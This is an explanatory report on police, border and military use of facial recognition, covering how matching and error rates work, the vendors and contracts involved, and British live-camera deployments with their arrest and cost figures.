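# Facial recognition for law enforcement and defence: the commercial case, the accuracy problems and the ethical objections

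## How facial recognition works and where police and armies use it

Facial recognition is software that measures how alike two pictures of faces are. Police forces, immigration agencies and armies use it mainly to identify unknown people. They submit a picture of the person, and the software compares it with pictures of people whose names they already have. Like fingerprinting and iris scanning, it is a form of biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies or behaviour. Unlike a fingerprint scanner, it works at a distance, on old photographs as well as new ones, and without the person's knowledge.

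### From picture to match

The picture of the unknown person is called the probe image. The stored, named pictures make up the reference database, or gallery. The steps between the two discard nearly everything in the original picture. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a paper critical of the technology, gives the sizes for a typical modern system.

A frame from a surveillance camera holds about two million pixel values. The software first finds the face in the frame and marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the face by turning, scaling and cropping the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions, which leaves a square of 12,544 pixels. A neural network converts that square into a list of 512 numbers, called a template, and the software works only with templates from then on.

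None of the 512 numbers stands for anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose. The network learns to produce them from many labelled photographs. Google's FaceNet system used a well-known method in which each training step takes three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the distance between the two templates of the same person is smaller than the distance to the stranger's template by at least a fixed margin. After millions of steps, templates of the same person tend to be close together even when the lighting or expression changes.

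Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Two templates that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Products then put this score on their own scales, so interpreting a score requires knowing which product it came from. Some British police systems for scanning crowds score from 0 to 1 and report a match at 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. The French company Idemia's software produces scores in the thousands.

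In a database search, the software scores every stored template against the probe image and sorts them by score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes two settings that determine the results: the number of top matches to return, and the threshold, which is the score a stored face must exceed to be included. The software returns a ranked candidate list, and a person then decides whether any of the candidates is the right one. Without a threshold, the search always returns the closest matches, even if the person in the probe image is not in the database.

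### Verification, identification and the three police uses

Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison, called verification, in which the phone checks a new face against a single stored template. Naming a stranger takes a one-to-many search, called identification. This is much harder, because every extra face in the database is another chance for someone else to resemble the person being searched for. US Customs and Border Protection does both at airports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). It checks departing travellers against their own documents, and also searches for a traveller's face among everyone expected at that airport that day.

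Police run one-to-many searches in three ways, and much of the public argument goes wrong by treating them as one.

Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event. A British detective can have a frame from a shop camera searched against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, an operator checks them, and any match goes to the investigating officers. POST counted 252,798 such searches by British police in 2024. When the National Physical Laboratory tested software for this job, it assumed lists of up to 200 faces, though lists in real cases may be shorter.

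Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, a short list of people police are looking for that day. If a similarity score exceeds the threshold, the system alerts an operator, who looks at the two pictures and passes the alert to an officer on the street. The officer decides whether to stop the person. All this has to happen before the person walks off, so speed matters more than it does for a detective at a desk. If there is no match, the system automatically deletes the passer-by's image. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* describes cameras mounted on lamp posts in that London borough, whereas earlier London deployments had needed a van.

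In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone, usually with a phone, and searches a database on the spot. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, said in Computer Weekly that a trial would last six months and use around 100 devices. He argued that officers could check a person's details in the street instead of arresting them and going to a police station. The trial had begun by 20 November 2026, when the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that it allows scans without consent. The photographs are usually good because the officer is facing the person and can take another. The list of possible matches is also short, with six faces allowed in the National Physical Laboratory's tests.

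### Recognition is not face analysis

Facial analysis software guesses a person's age, sex or mood from their face, but does not identify them. Slides by Grother, who works on face testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define recognition as determining who is in an image and analysis as determining what can be said about it. NIST split its testing programme into these two categories in 2023.

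A program can be good at identifying faces and bad at detecting emotions, or the reverse. For example, it might correctly match two photographs of a man without detecting that he is angry. Lawmakers often treat the two tasks as one anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites one bill before Congress that defines facial recognition to include inferring emotions, and another that covers only identifying and verifying individuals. It also warns that a ban with a broad definition could apply to people unlocking their own phones.

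### Two ways to be right or wrong

A search can fail by missing a person who is in the database, or by naming somebody when the right person is not there. Testers therefore measure two rates, over two separate sets of searches:

True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

False positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

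Suppose an officer searches for ten people, five of whom are in the database. The stored pictures of those five score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.55. For the five who are not in the database, the closest look-alikes score 0.66, 0.62, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.38. With the threshold at 0.60, the software finds four of the five people in the database, a true positive rate of 80%. It also returns a stranger for two of the five who are not in it, a false positive rate of 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes both false matches but lowers the true positive rate to 60%.

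The false alert rate is calculated slightly differently for live use. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past the camera, including those on the watchlist. If the same ten people walked past with the threshold at 0.60, the same mistakes would give a false alert rate of 2/10, or 20%. In a real crowd hardly anybody is on the watchlist, so the two calculations give almost the same result.

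The true positive rate is harder to measure in the street, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The College's solution is for police to add their own officers or staff to a special watchlist, send them past the camera, and count how often the system recognises them.

### From mug books to neural networks

Researchers in the 1960s mapped facial features by hand and got computers to recognise up to ten different faces. Thirty years later the field still had no standard test. Most research groups evaluated their programs on their own photographs, typically of fewer than 50 people and taken under favourable conditions.

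In September 1993 a counterdrug programme of the US Department of Defense began to fund a project called FERET through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes how the project paid for new algorithms, built a shared collection of photographs, and kept part of it back so that developers could not tune their programs to the test. The gallery held photographs of 317 people in August 1994 and 831 in March 1995.

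The two jobs that FERET concentrated on are still the main ones. One was searching an electronic mug book, which would show the 20 faces most like a surveillance photograph and leave the decision to a trained officer. The other was picking a few individuals out of a large crowd of strangers, such as suspected terrorists at an airport.

Scanning crowds first drew wide public attention in January 2001, when hidden cameras at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of 100,000 people without their knowledge (Los Angeles Times, *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals*, 2001). The system picked out 19 people with criminal histories, none of them "significant" according to the Tampa authorities, and no arrests followed. In *Super Bowl Surveillance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Woodward (2001) explains that the software measured distances and angles between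 points such as the nostrils and the corners of the eyes. Woodward thought the trial a prudent precaution. It was nearly worthless as a test of the technology, because nobody knew how many people on the watch list were in the stadium. Tampa's police also tried scanning crowds in the Ybor City nightlife district that year, but gave up two years later, according to FOX 13 News' *Sheriff defends use of facial recognition to fight crime*.

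Facial recognition worked better for searching mugshots. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Pinellas County launched its own search system in 2001 and put it in patrol cars in 2004. Deputies could plug a camera into the car's laptop and get a gallery of possible matches in under 30 seconds. By 2009 they had made 496 arrests that the office could attribute directly to the system, according to *Florida Facial Recognition System Unmasks Identity, Boosts Arrests*, an article listed by the US National Institute of Justice. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), from Georgetown University's law school, reported that the system had grown to cover over 33 million faces and that 243 agencies were running close to 8,000 searches a month. About 22 million of those faces came from Florida driving licences and identity cards, so searches now covered much of the state's adult population as well as people who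 had been arrested.

All this happened with software that was poor by present standards. Until the early 2010s, engineers decided by hand which features of a face to measure. Then neural networks began to learn the features from very large amounts of data. *Deep learning and face recognition* (2019) compares two landmark systems on a test of whether two photographs show the same person. Facebook's DeepFace, trained on 4.4 million images, was right 97.35% of the time. Google's FaceNet, trained on 200 million, was right 99.63% of the time.

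One-to-many searches improved just as sharply. NIST (2018) found that searches failed to return a person who was in the database 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. All the best programs in the 2018 round used the new kind of network. That evaluation used more than 30 million still photographs, but faces are much harder to identify in street footage.

The databases police could search grew as facial recognition became more accurate. The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites and sold police the ability to search them, a practice that became widely known in 2020. These searches could return people who had neither an arrest record nor a driving licence.

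### Who uses it in 2026

Britain has quickly expanded police use of live facial recognition, and it publishes enough data to track the change. Live systems scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces there were using live recognition, according to POST, while police in Scotland and Northern Ireland used only retrospective searches. The government has since paid £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

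More police forces took up facial recognition through the autumn. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in their first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). Police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 passers-by in their first deployment and matched none of them, according to the news digest Crow's Nest (2026, *Norwich police used live facial recognition*). Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, using equipment from South Wales.

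Some British councils, as well as the police, now scan streets with facial recognition. Liberty Investigates found in *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) that Preston and North Tyneside councils each run more than 100 cameras with live facial recognition, partly to tackle anti-social behaviour.

In the United States, the biggest recent expansion has been at the border. Since 26 December 2025, federal rules have extended facial recognition to all noncitizens who enter or leave the country by air, sea or land, while citizens may decline. Away from the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents have reportedly been photographing people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which searches government images for a match. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency does not have to let anyone opt out. Local practice varies, and cities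 such as Boston and Portland, Oregon, strictly limit the technology.

Police in India also use facial recognition in crowds. Delhi Police sent a facial recognition van to a market during the Diwali season, according to a press report listed in Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026). India's Supreme Court has agreed to hear from the authorities on a challenge to the technology's use at protests. In Andhra Pradesh, a southern state, police opened a command centre in November that combines facial recognition with drones.

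Armies also use the same search. Israeli soldiers have used it on Palestinians at West Bank checkpoints, and Ukraine's defence ministry has used it to identify dead Russian soldiers.

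## Who buys it, who sells it and why

Police forces, border agencies and armies buy facial recognition because they have far more pictures of strangers than their staff can identify. The sellers range from a large Japanese electronics group to a small American company that built its database from pictures copied from the internet. The contracts are often small.

### What the buyers need

A serious crime can produce more video than a team of detectives can watch. When the British government opened PoliceAI, a national centre for artificial intelligence in policing, in June 2026, it cited a kidnapping case in which software went through 800 hours of footage in three hours. One officer watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would have needed 100 days. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* doesn't specify whether the software used facial recognition, so the case is better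 evidence of how much footage police have to review than of how well facial recognition can search it.

Facial recognition also suits minor crimes, which police can't spend days investigating. A shop camera may have a clear picture of someone stealing a jacket, and submitting one frame to a database takes minutes. Police Professional reports that British forces will get tools for identifying suspects in footage the public sends in from doorbells, phones and security cameras, along with new money to tackle crime against shops.

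Police are also short of money and people. In England and Wales, 37 of the 43 forces reported a budget shortfall in 2025/26, totalling £450 million, according to *Police Reform at a Glance*, an analysis by the London security think tank RUSI. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that policing will fail unless it can match criminals' use of technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

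The staffing argument is stronger for retrospective searches than for live recognition. A retrospective search can replace hours of circulating a picture and asking whether anyone knows the face. Live recognition still needs officers on the street to stop anyone it flags.

Border and immigration agencies have plenty of money and are under political pressure to find people. Their agents also need to identify anyone they stop without documents before doing much else. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had $28.7 billion for 2025, nearly triple its 2024 budget, and at least another $56.25 billion over the following three years, according to Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026).

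Soldiers also need to identify people, but with less information than police have. Those people may carry false papers or none, and may not appear in any police file. US Special Operations Command has asked companies about facial recognition, voice identification and rapid DNA analysis, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*. The trade publication suggests that in Asia and the Pacific the job may be less to identify fighters than to work out whom a sailor or businessman really works for.

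### The companies that make the algorithms

The oldest kind of seller makes the matching software, and the customer supplies the images of faces. These sellers include NEC of Japan, Idemia of France, Cognitec of Germany, Corsight of Israel and ROC of the United States. Some sell directly to police, while others sell through resellers, which combine the software with cameras, computers and support.

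In April 2025 BlueLight Commercial, which buys on behalf of British police, chose three approved suppliers of live facial recognition software: NEC's British software arm, Digital Barriers and Bedroq. Forces can now run short competitions among the three instead of starting a full tender each time. BlueLight Commercial's *National Framework for Live Facial Recognition Software* (2025) values the agreement at £20 million and records 13 bids, ten of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 65% of the marks and price for 35%.

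The £20 million is a ceiling, as BlueLight Commercial (2025) gives the value in a companion notice as between zero and £20 million over four years to March 2029. Individual orders have been much smaller. Thames Valley Police and the Hampshire force agreed to pay NEC £89,271.96 for software, hardware and five years' support for two mobile units, according to a copy of the award notice, Stotles' *Provision of Live Facial Recognition Software, Hardware and associated Support and Maintenance*. Each unit therefore costs about £9,000 a year, much less than a constable's pay.

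British Transport Police, which covers the railways, agreed to pay Bedroq £140,234.40 for 11 months from November 2025, according to the government register Contracts Finder (2025). This may not be the far worse deal it appears to be, because neither notice itemises what the price includes and the railway contract may cover much more equipment. Published totals show the scale of spending but are a poor basis for comparing suppliers.

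Specialist companies in this business can be small. ROC, an American company formerly called Rank One Computing, raised $24 million when it went public in February 2026, at a price that valued it at $114 million (Renaissance Capital, 2026). It once sold only an algorithm but now also sells software for analysing live and recorded video, so it competes with resellers and camera companies as well.

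### Clearview AI sells the faces too

Clearview's customers don't need their own database because they subscribe to the company's, which it copied from the web. A search returns similar faces, often with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may identify a person's name, employer or friends, which a police mugshot would not.

The pictures cost Clearview little to acquire, and rivals cannot easily offer buyers the same collection. The company keeps raising its figure for the collection's size, and recent contract documents and marketing give it as 50, 60 and 70 billion images. These are totals for images rather than people, and one person may appear in hundreds.

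US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started with small orders in June 2025, spending $30,000 on Clearview for Border Patrol agents in the Spokane sector and $15,000 for those in Yuma. In February 2026 it bought 15 licences for its intelligence units and National Targeting Center for $225,000 a year, or $15,000 each, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. That is less than 0.1% of the $315 million Congress gave the agency for targeting operations in the 2026 fiscal year. A purchase this small can escape notice because Congress approves the broad category, and the particular product may appear only in procurement records.

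US Army special forces paid a similar price, buying five Clearview licences for $78,750 in March 2026, with options that could take the total to $339,415 by March 2030. The order went through Octaris, an intelligence company founded in 2024. In its justification, the Army named only two competitors in use, PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID, and judged neither accurate enough, so it specified Clearview by brand.

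ICE is a bigger customer. It spent nearly $4 million on Clearview, partly to investigate people it believed had assaulted officers, according to 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) puts ICE's contract at $9.2 million. Both figures may well describe the same deal, with the smaller being the money committed so far and the larger the maximum, as in the Army's case.

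The Bureau of Indian Affairs, whose officers police many Native American reservations, issued a notice that it intended to buy six Clearview AI accounts, without competition, for missing-person investigations. Citing the bureau's own records, Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that Clearview was already running there months earlier.

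Clearview is not yet a large business. It earned about $16 million a year from subscriptions and was not profitable when it appointed new co-chief executives to pursue federal work, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. That revenue equals about 1,070 licences at CBP's price. The company had many local police customers but had struggled for four years to win federal ones.

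Clearview's method of collecting pictures is its main liability. California, Vermont and Illinois had active litigation against it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview betting on political ties to grow federal contracts*, and several countries have ruled against the company. An algorithm maker such as NEC avoids most of that risk because the police supply the pictures.

### Companies that already sell the cameras

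Platform companies have a different advantage because police already use their cameras and store evidence on their systems. Police can add face search by switching on a feature, without approving a new supplier or carrying new equipment.

In 2019, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on them. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers in the trial received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches afterwards.

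Flock Safety sells networks of number-plate cameras to American police. Up to 2025 it said that its products did not recognise faces. Such networks still matter to the facial recognition market because they have accustomed police to paying a subscription for searchable records of public movement. A company that runs one already has the customers and the cameras, and would need only face-matching software.

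### Cheap searches, growing databases and old software

Most of the expense comes before the first search, from training the network, assembling the database, connecting it to police systems and teaching staff to use it. After that, each search takes a little computing time and a few minutes for a person to review the results.

If a Clearview licence at $15,000 a year puts no cap on searches, an agency that runs one search each working day pays about $60 a search, while one that runs 20 a day pays about $3. The falling price per search encourages agencies to use the software in cases that would never have justified the cost of an investigator. The Congressional Research Service lists low cost and ease of expansion among the technology's attractions.

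A bigger database also makes every existing licence more useful, since a search can identify only people whose pictures are in it. Agencies therefore gain by sharing pictures and keeping them for a long time. ICE's phone app, for example, sends faces to a CBP system for comparison, and CBP may keep pictures of some noncitizens for up to 75 years. But a bigger database is also more likely to contain look-alikes.

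Customers find it harder to leave a supplier than to join one, because each company's network produces templates that can't usefully be compared with another company's. A force that changes supplier has to recompute a template for every stored picture. Computers can do that fairly quickly, but choosing a new threshold, repeating the accuracy tests, rewriting procedures and retraining staff take much longer. Upgrading to a new version from the same supplier can involve much of the same work.

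Some police forces keep using old facial recognition software for years. Britain's Police National Database was still running a Cognitec release from 2020 when government scientists tested it in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. By then Cognitec had issued several newer versions and completely replaced the part that finds faces. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec program in 2011 and never updated it. In 2025 they replaced it with their own adaptation of open-source software.

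Between the versions that Cognitec submitted for American government testing in 2018 and 2024, the false match rate for the group its software confused most often fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. A police force that never upgraded its software would have missed that improvement, even if its supplier's claims about the latest product were true.

The Home Office plans to offer police forces a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027. The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's software for that job, so Idemia looks likely to replace Cognitec. Cognitec's release will be about seven years old by then.

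Police may also need a supplier's help to fix problems they discover themselves. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found signs of racial bias. The force then had to work with its software provider to review the results and seek an update, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force later revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to resume.

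Contract terms can ease or worsen lock-in. Thames Valley and Hampshire's deal with NEC could run for seven years if they use both extensions, while British Transport Police could reconsider after 11 months. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators should limit how long each version of the software can be used. That seems sensible, since an upgrade is easy to postpone when the old version still returns plausible faces.

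### Britain's vans, from ten towards fifty

Police use of live facial recognition in Britain was growing fast before the national government began buying vans. Police sent out vans at least 256 times in 2024, up from 63 in 2023, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*.

In 2025 the Home Office supplied ten live facial recognition vans to seven police forces. Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire and Bedfordshire received their own, while Surrey and Sussex shared theirs, as did Thames Valley and Hampshire, according to Rowe's *Live Facial Recognition vans*. In January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced 40 more, which would bring the total to 50.

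The government set aside £11.6 million for live recognition and its national coordination, which would be £290,000 for each of the 40 vans if all of it went on them. The real price of a van is probably lower because the sum also covers coordination, but it is still far more than the roughly £45,000 per unit that Thames Valley and Hampshire agreed to pay for five years of software, hardware and support. The matching software is a small part of the cost of a deployment, which also includes officers' wages.

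Official figures for the expansion differ slightly. In January ministers spoke of a five-fold increase, from ten vans to 50. In June the government said that 40 more units would triple capacity, which implies an increase from 20 to 60. The most likely explanation is that the later count includes vans that London's Metropolitan Police and other forces had bought themselves. The Home Office repeated the claim of tripling in November but did not say how many vans had been delivered.

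The number of vans also understates how many forces can use them, because forces lend them to each other. Bedfordshire lent its vans to neighbouring Cambridgeshire for use in Peterborough, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Avon and Somerset Police also borrowed from South Wales, which gave it a chance to learn from an experienced force.

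A separate, larger sum of over £26 million is for a national facial recognition system. Police in every part of the country already routinely run retrospective searches, so this system will probably contribute to more investigations than the vans, although the vans get more attention because people can see them.

### Benchmark scores and market forecasts

Companies enter NIST's face-matching tests voluntarily. NIST publishes error rates for many combinations of pictures and settings, so companies can choose which results to advertise. A company can truthfully advertise a high ranking in one table even if its customers use a different version of its software on much worse pictures.

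The Army justified its purchase from Clearview by stating that NIST had confirmed the company's "superior accuracy and reliability", with a rating of 99.85%. NIST doesn't endorse products, and Biometric Update traced both the number and the phrase to a Clearview press release from November 2021. NIST had tested Clearview's algorithm on mugshots, in a collection of 12 million photographs. The Army was buying searches of 50 billion images, over 4,000 times as many, for use on whatever pictures soldiers could get, so the test did not measure the service it was buying.

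Cognitec told Biometric Update that the algorithm it submitted to NIST in 2024 falls between the one in Britain's police database and the one in its current product, so its latest NIST score doesn't show the exact performance of either. Buyers assessing any vendor need to know whether NIST tested the version they would be buying, with pictures like theirs and a database of similar size.

Market forecasts deserve suspicion. MarketsandMarkets, a research company, put the world market for facial recognition at $6.3 billion in 2023 and forecast $13.4 billion for 2028. Grand View Research put it at $5.15 billion in 2022, growing by 14.9% a year, which implies $5.9 billion in 2023 and about $11.9 billion in 2028. The two estimates therefore differ by about $0.4 billion for 2023 and $1.5 billion for 2028, partly because MarketsandMarkets assumed faster growth.

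MarketsandMarkets and Grand View define the market differently. MarketsandMarkets divides its total into software and services. Grand View includes facial analysis as well as recognition, and counts customers such as shops, hospitals and the car industry. Neither total measures what police and armies spend on facial recognition.

Both companies sell their full reports for thousands of dollars and give away the headline numbers as advertising. A report is easier to sell if it describes a large, fast-growing market, and outsiders can't check the calculations behind it. The contracts above are much better evidence, and they suggest that police software is a modest business. Clearview's total annual revenue is about 0.25% of MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2023.

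### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft step back

In June 2020, the three best-known technology companies in this market restricted their sales within four days of one another. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were under way across the United States, and researchers had already shown that commercial face software made more errors on darker-skinned women.

IBM went further than Amazon or Microsoft. It told Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and that it opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, though it still allowed groups that search for missing and trafficked children to use it. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law to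 govern it.

Their positions have since diverged. In 2021 Amazon extended its ban on police use of Rekognition's face matching until further notice, but law enforcement could still use the service for other tasks. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, with the stated purpose of finding items such as weapons in images.

In 2022 Microsoft retired or limited features said to infer emotion, age and gender, the Congressional Research Service notes. In 2024 the company barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Its condition for returning remains unmet, since Congress was still weighing competing bills in May 2026.

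In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract from the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that this was consistent with the position in its 2020 letter to Congress, because the platform was neither a general-purpose product nor a tool for mass surveillance. That is defensible on the letter's wording, but the contract would have surprised many people who read the letter in 2020.

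The withdrawals did little to stop police from buying the technology. NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and Clearview kept selling it, and the departure of three much larger competitors gave them an opportunity.

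## What police gain from it

Facial recognition can help police identify a stranger in a picture or find someone whose name they already know. Police mostly use retrospective searches to identify people and live cameras to find them. The most impressive individual cases involve retrospective searches, but the best statistics are for live cameras, because police count the faces, alerts and arrests at each deployment.

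### Putting a name to a face

In June 2018 a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland. Police caught him at the scene, but he wouldn't give his name and the fingerprint system was slow. Officers identified him by comparing his photograph with a state database of mugshots and driving licence pictures. Although he was already in custody, the search told police whose home and history to look into, which matters when nobody yet knows whether an attacker had help.

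Facial recognition contributed more to a child abuse case in 2019. Investigators at the US Department of Homeland Security had pictures of a man abusing a young girl, but didn't know who he was. An agent submitted his face to Clearview, which returned an Instagram photograph from a bodybuilding show in Las Vegas, with the man in the background behind the counter of a stall. Investigators traced him through the company that ran the stall, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison. A mugshot search would have failed unless police had arrested him before. The case is the strongest argument for a database as large as Clearview's, because it can identify an abuser from photographs other people posted, even if he posts none of himself.

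The same kind of search can clear an innocent person. After a fatal car crash in Fort Myers, Florida, in 2017, prosecutors charged the survivor, Andrew Conlyn, with vehicular homicide. Conlyn said that the friend who died had been driving. The police had not taken the name of a passer-by who pulled Conlyn from the wreck, but body camera footage showed the man's face. Clearview let Conlyn's lawyers run a search, which found him. He said that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

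Conlyn's lawyers needed the company's permission to do what thousands of police officers could do routinely. Retrospective searches probably also protect some innocent people by leading detectives to the right suspect before they settle on the wrong one, though nobody can count the arrests avoided this way.

There is less good evidence that facial recognition helps find missing people, although its supporters often mention this use. ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023), from an American technology think tank, lists finding missing children among the technology's uses. Delhi Police reported in 2018 that a trial on about 45,000 children in children's homes had recognised nearly 3,000 who were missing. But in 2019 a government ministry told the Delhi High Court that the system could not tell boys from girls, so many of those matches may have been wrong.

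Essex Police, in England, says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that live recognition has helped it protect several people who were missing or at risk of harm, but the force gives no details of the cases. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) objects that police in the capital don't use the technology to find missing people.

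These cases show that searches can help police, but not how often they do. Police and vendors publicise their successes, and a search that returns nobody useful rarely makes the news. The yearly count of British retrospective searches doesn't show this either, because it includes the failures. A better measure would be the number of searches that led detectives to a person they had not already identified.

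### Finding wanted people in a crowd

Live recognition is useful because no officer can memorise a watchlist. Essex Police compare it to asking an officer to stand in a high street with pictures of 1,000 people and spot them as they pass. The force's watchlists are about twice that long. People wanted by the police also move house, give false names and avoid answering the door, but many still go shopping, and cameras can spot them there.

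The best results come from fixed cameras at either end of Croydon's high street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the force ran 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, about seven per operation. There was one false alert, and officers let the person go after a short conversation.

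One woman the police arrested had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, since missing a court date over an assault in 2004. Officers also arrested a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November, and another who had been wanted for voyeurism for more than six months. A further 37 arrests were for breaking conditions set by a court. One man had breached his electronic tag conditions in a case of intentional strangulation and assaults on emergency workers, and went to prison for 18 months.

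Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests across London between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned over three million faces in that period and produced ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces over most of 2025.

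Essex Police makes fewer arrests per face scanned. Across 16 deployments listed on its website, the force scanned a total of 281,344 faces and made 44 arrests.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| London, most of 2025 | 3.5 million | 1,010 | about 3,500 |
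| Essex, 16 deployments | 281,344 | 44 | about 6,400 |

The London figures overlap, and all count faces rather than individuals, so a commuter who passes twice is counted twice. A later figure for Essex is similar. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the vendor's count of 353,000 faces since deployments resumed in April 2026, or about 6,200 per arrest.

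Essex's earlier record looks much worse. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the force scanned 2.5 million people before the pause, and the force counts just over 120 arrests since August 2024. That would be roughly one arrest for every 20,000 faces. The force's website lists only 108,000 faces over 76 deployments, which can't be right because the 16 deployments above scanned more than twice as many. Essex should publish a corrected total.

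A correct alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. The 16 Essex deployments produced 145 alerts, all recorded by the force as correct. Those alerts led to 118 successful stops, 44 arrests and 49 other outcomes, which leaves 25 stops with no recorded result. Some of the people stopped in those cases may have been on the watchlist because of a court order that they turned out to be obeying.

Results from smaller forces vary widely. Elworthy reported in September 2026 that Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,534 faces in its first two operations, both in Peterborough, and got ten alerts, nine of which officers confirmed. That is one confirmed alert for every 6,300 faces, and arrests would be rarer. Sussex had 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, or one per 3,000, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Sussex Police called the technology "100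 percent" accurate because every alert was correct, but that measure leaves out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. In a test, Essex's system missed about half of the actors on the watchlist.

The Norwich deployment that scanned over 7,000 faces without a match is weak evidence for or against using facial recognition there. A crowd that size would produce no alerts nearly 30% of the time at Peterborough's alert rate, but only about 3% of the time at Essex's. One deployment without a match doesn't show that Norwich should stop, although a series of them would.

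### What an arrest costs

The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on how long the operations ran, so it understates the officer time per arrest, because several officers work on each operation. At that rate, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours of operations, or just over four hours per operation. The Metropolitan Police say specialist officers and neighbourhood teams worked throughout, but not how many there were.

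If ten officers took part, each Croydon arrest would have taken almost six officer-hours. Each Essex arrest would have taken about 15, if Essex used the same number of officers for the same length of time. At an assumed £40 per officer-hour, each arrest would have cost roughly £230 in Croydon and £610 in Essex. These figures exclude the costs of equipment, preparing the watchlist and processing suspects after arrest.

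Even at several times these prices, live recognition could be good value for finding someone wanted for rape, because a detective could easily spend longer visiting old addresses. The expense is harder to justify for someone who missed a court date over a minor theft and would have come to the police's attention anyway. The fixed cameras also reduce costs, because staff can watch the pictures remotely and police can use their vans elsewhere.

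### What arrest counts leave out

Mark Rowley, London's police commissioner, calls live facial recognition "one of the biggest break throughs for policing" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, which reports a total of more than 2,100 arrests. The number of arrests doesn't by itself show the benefit, which is the difference between what happened with the cameras and what would have happened without them.

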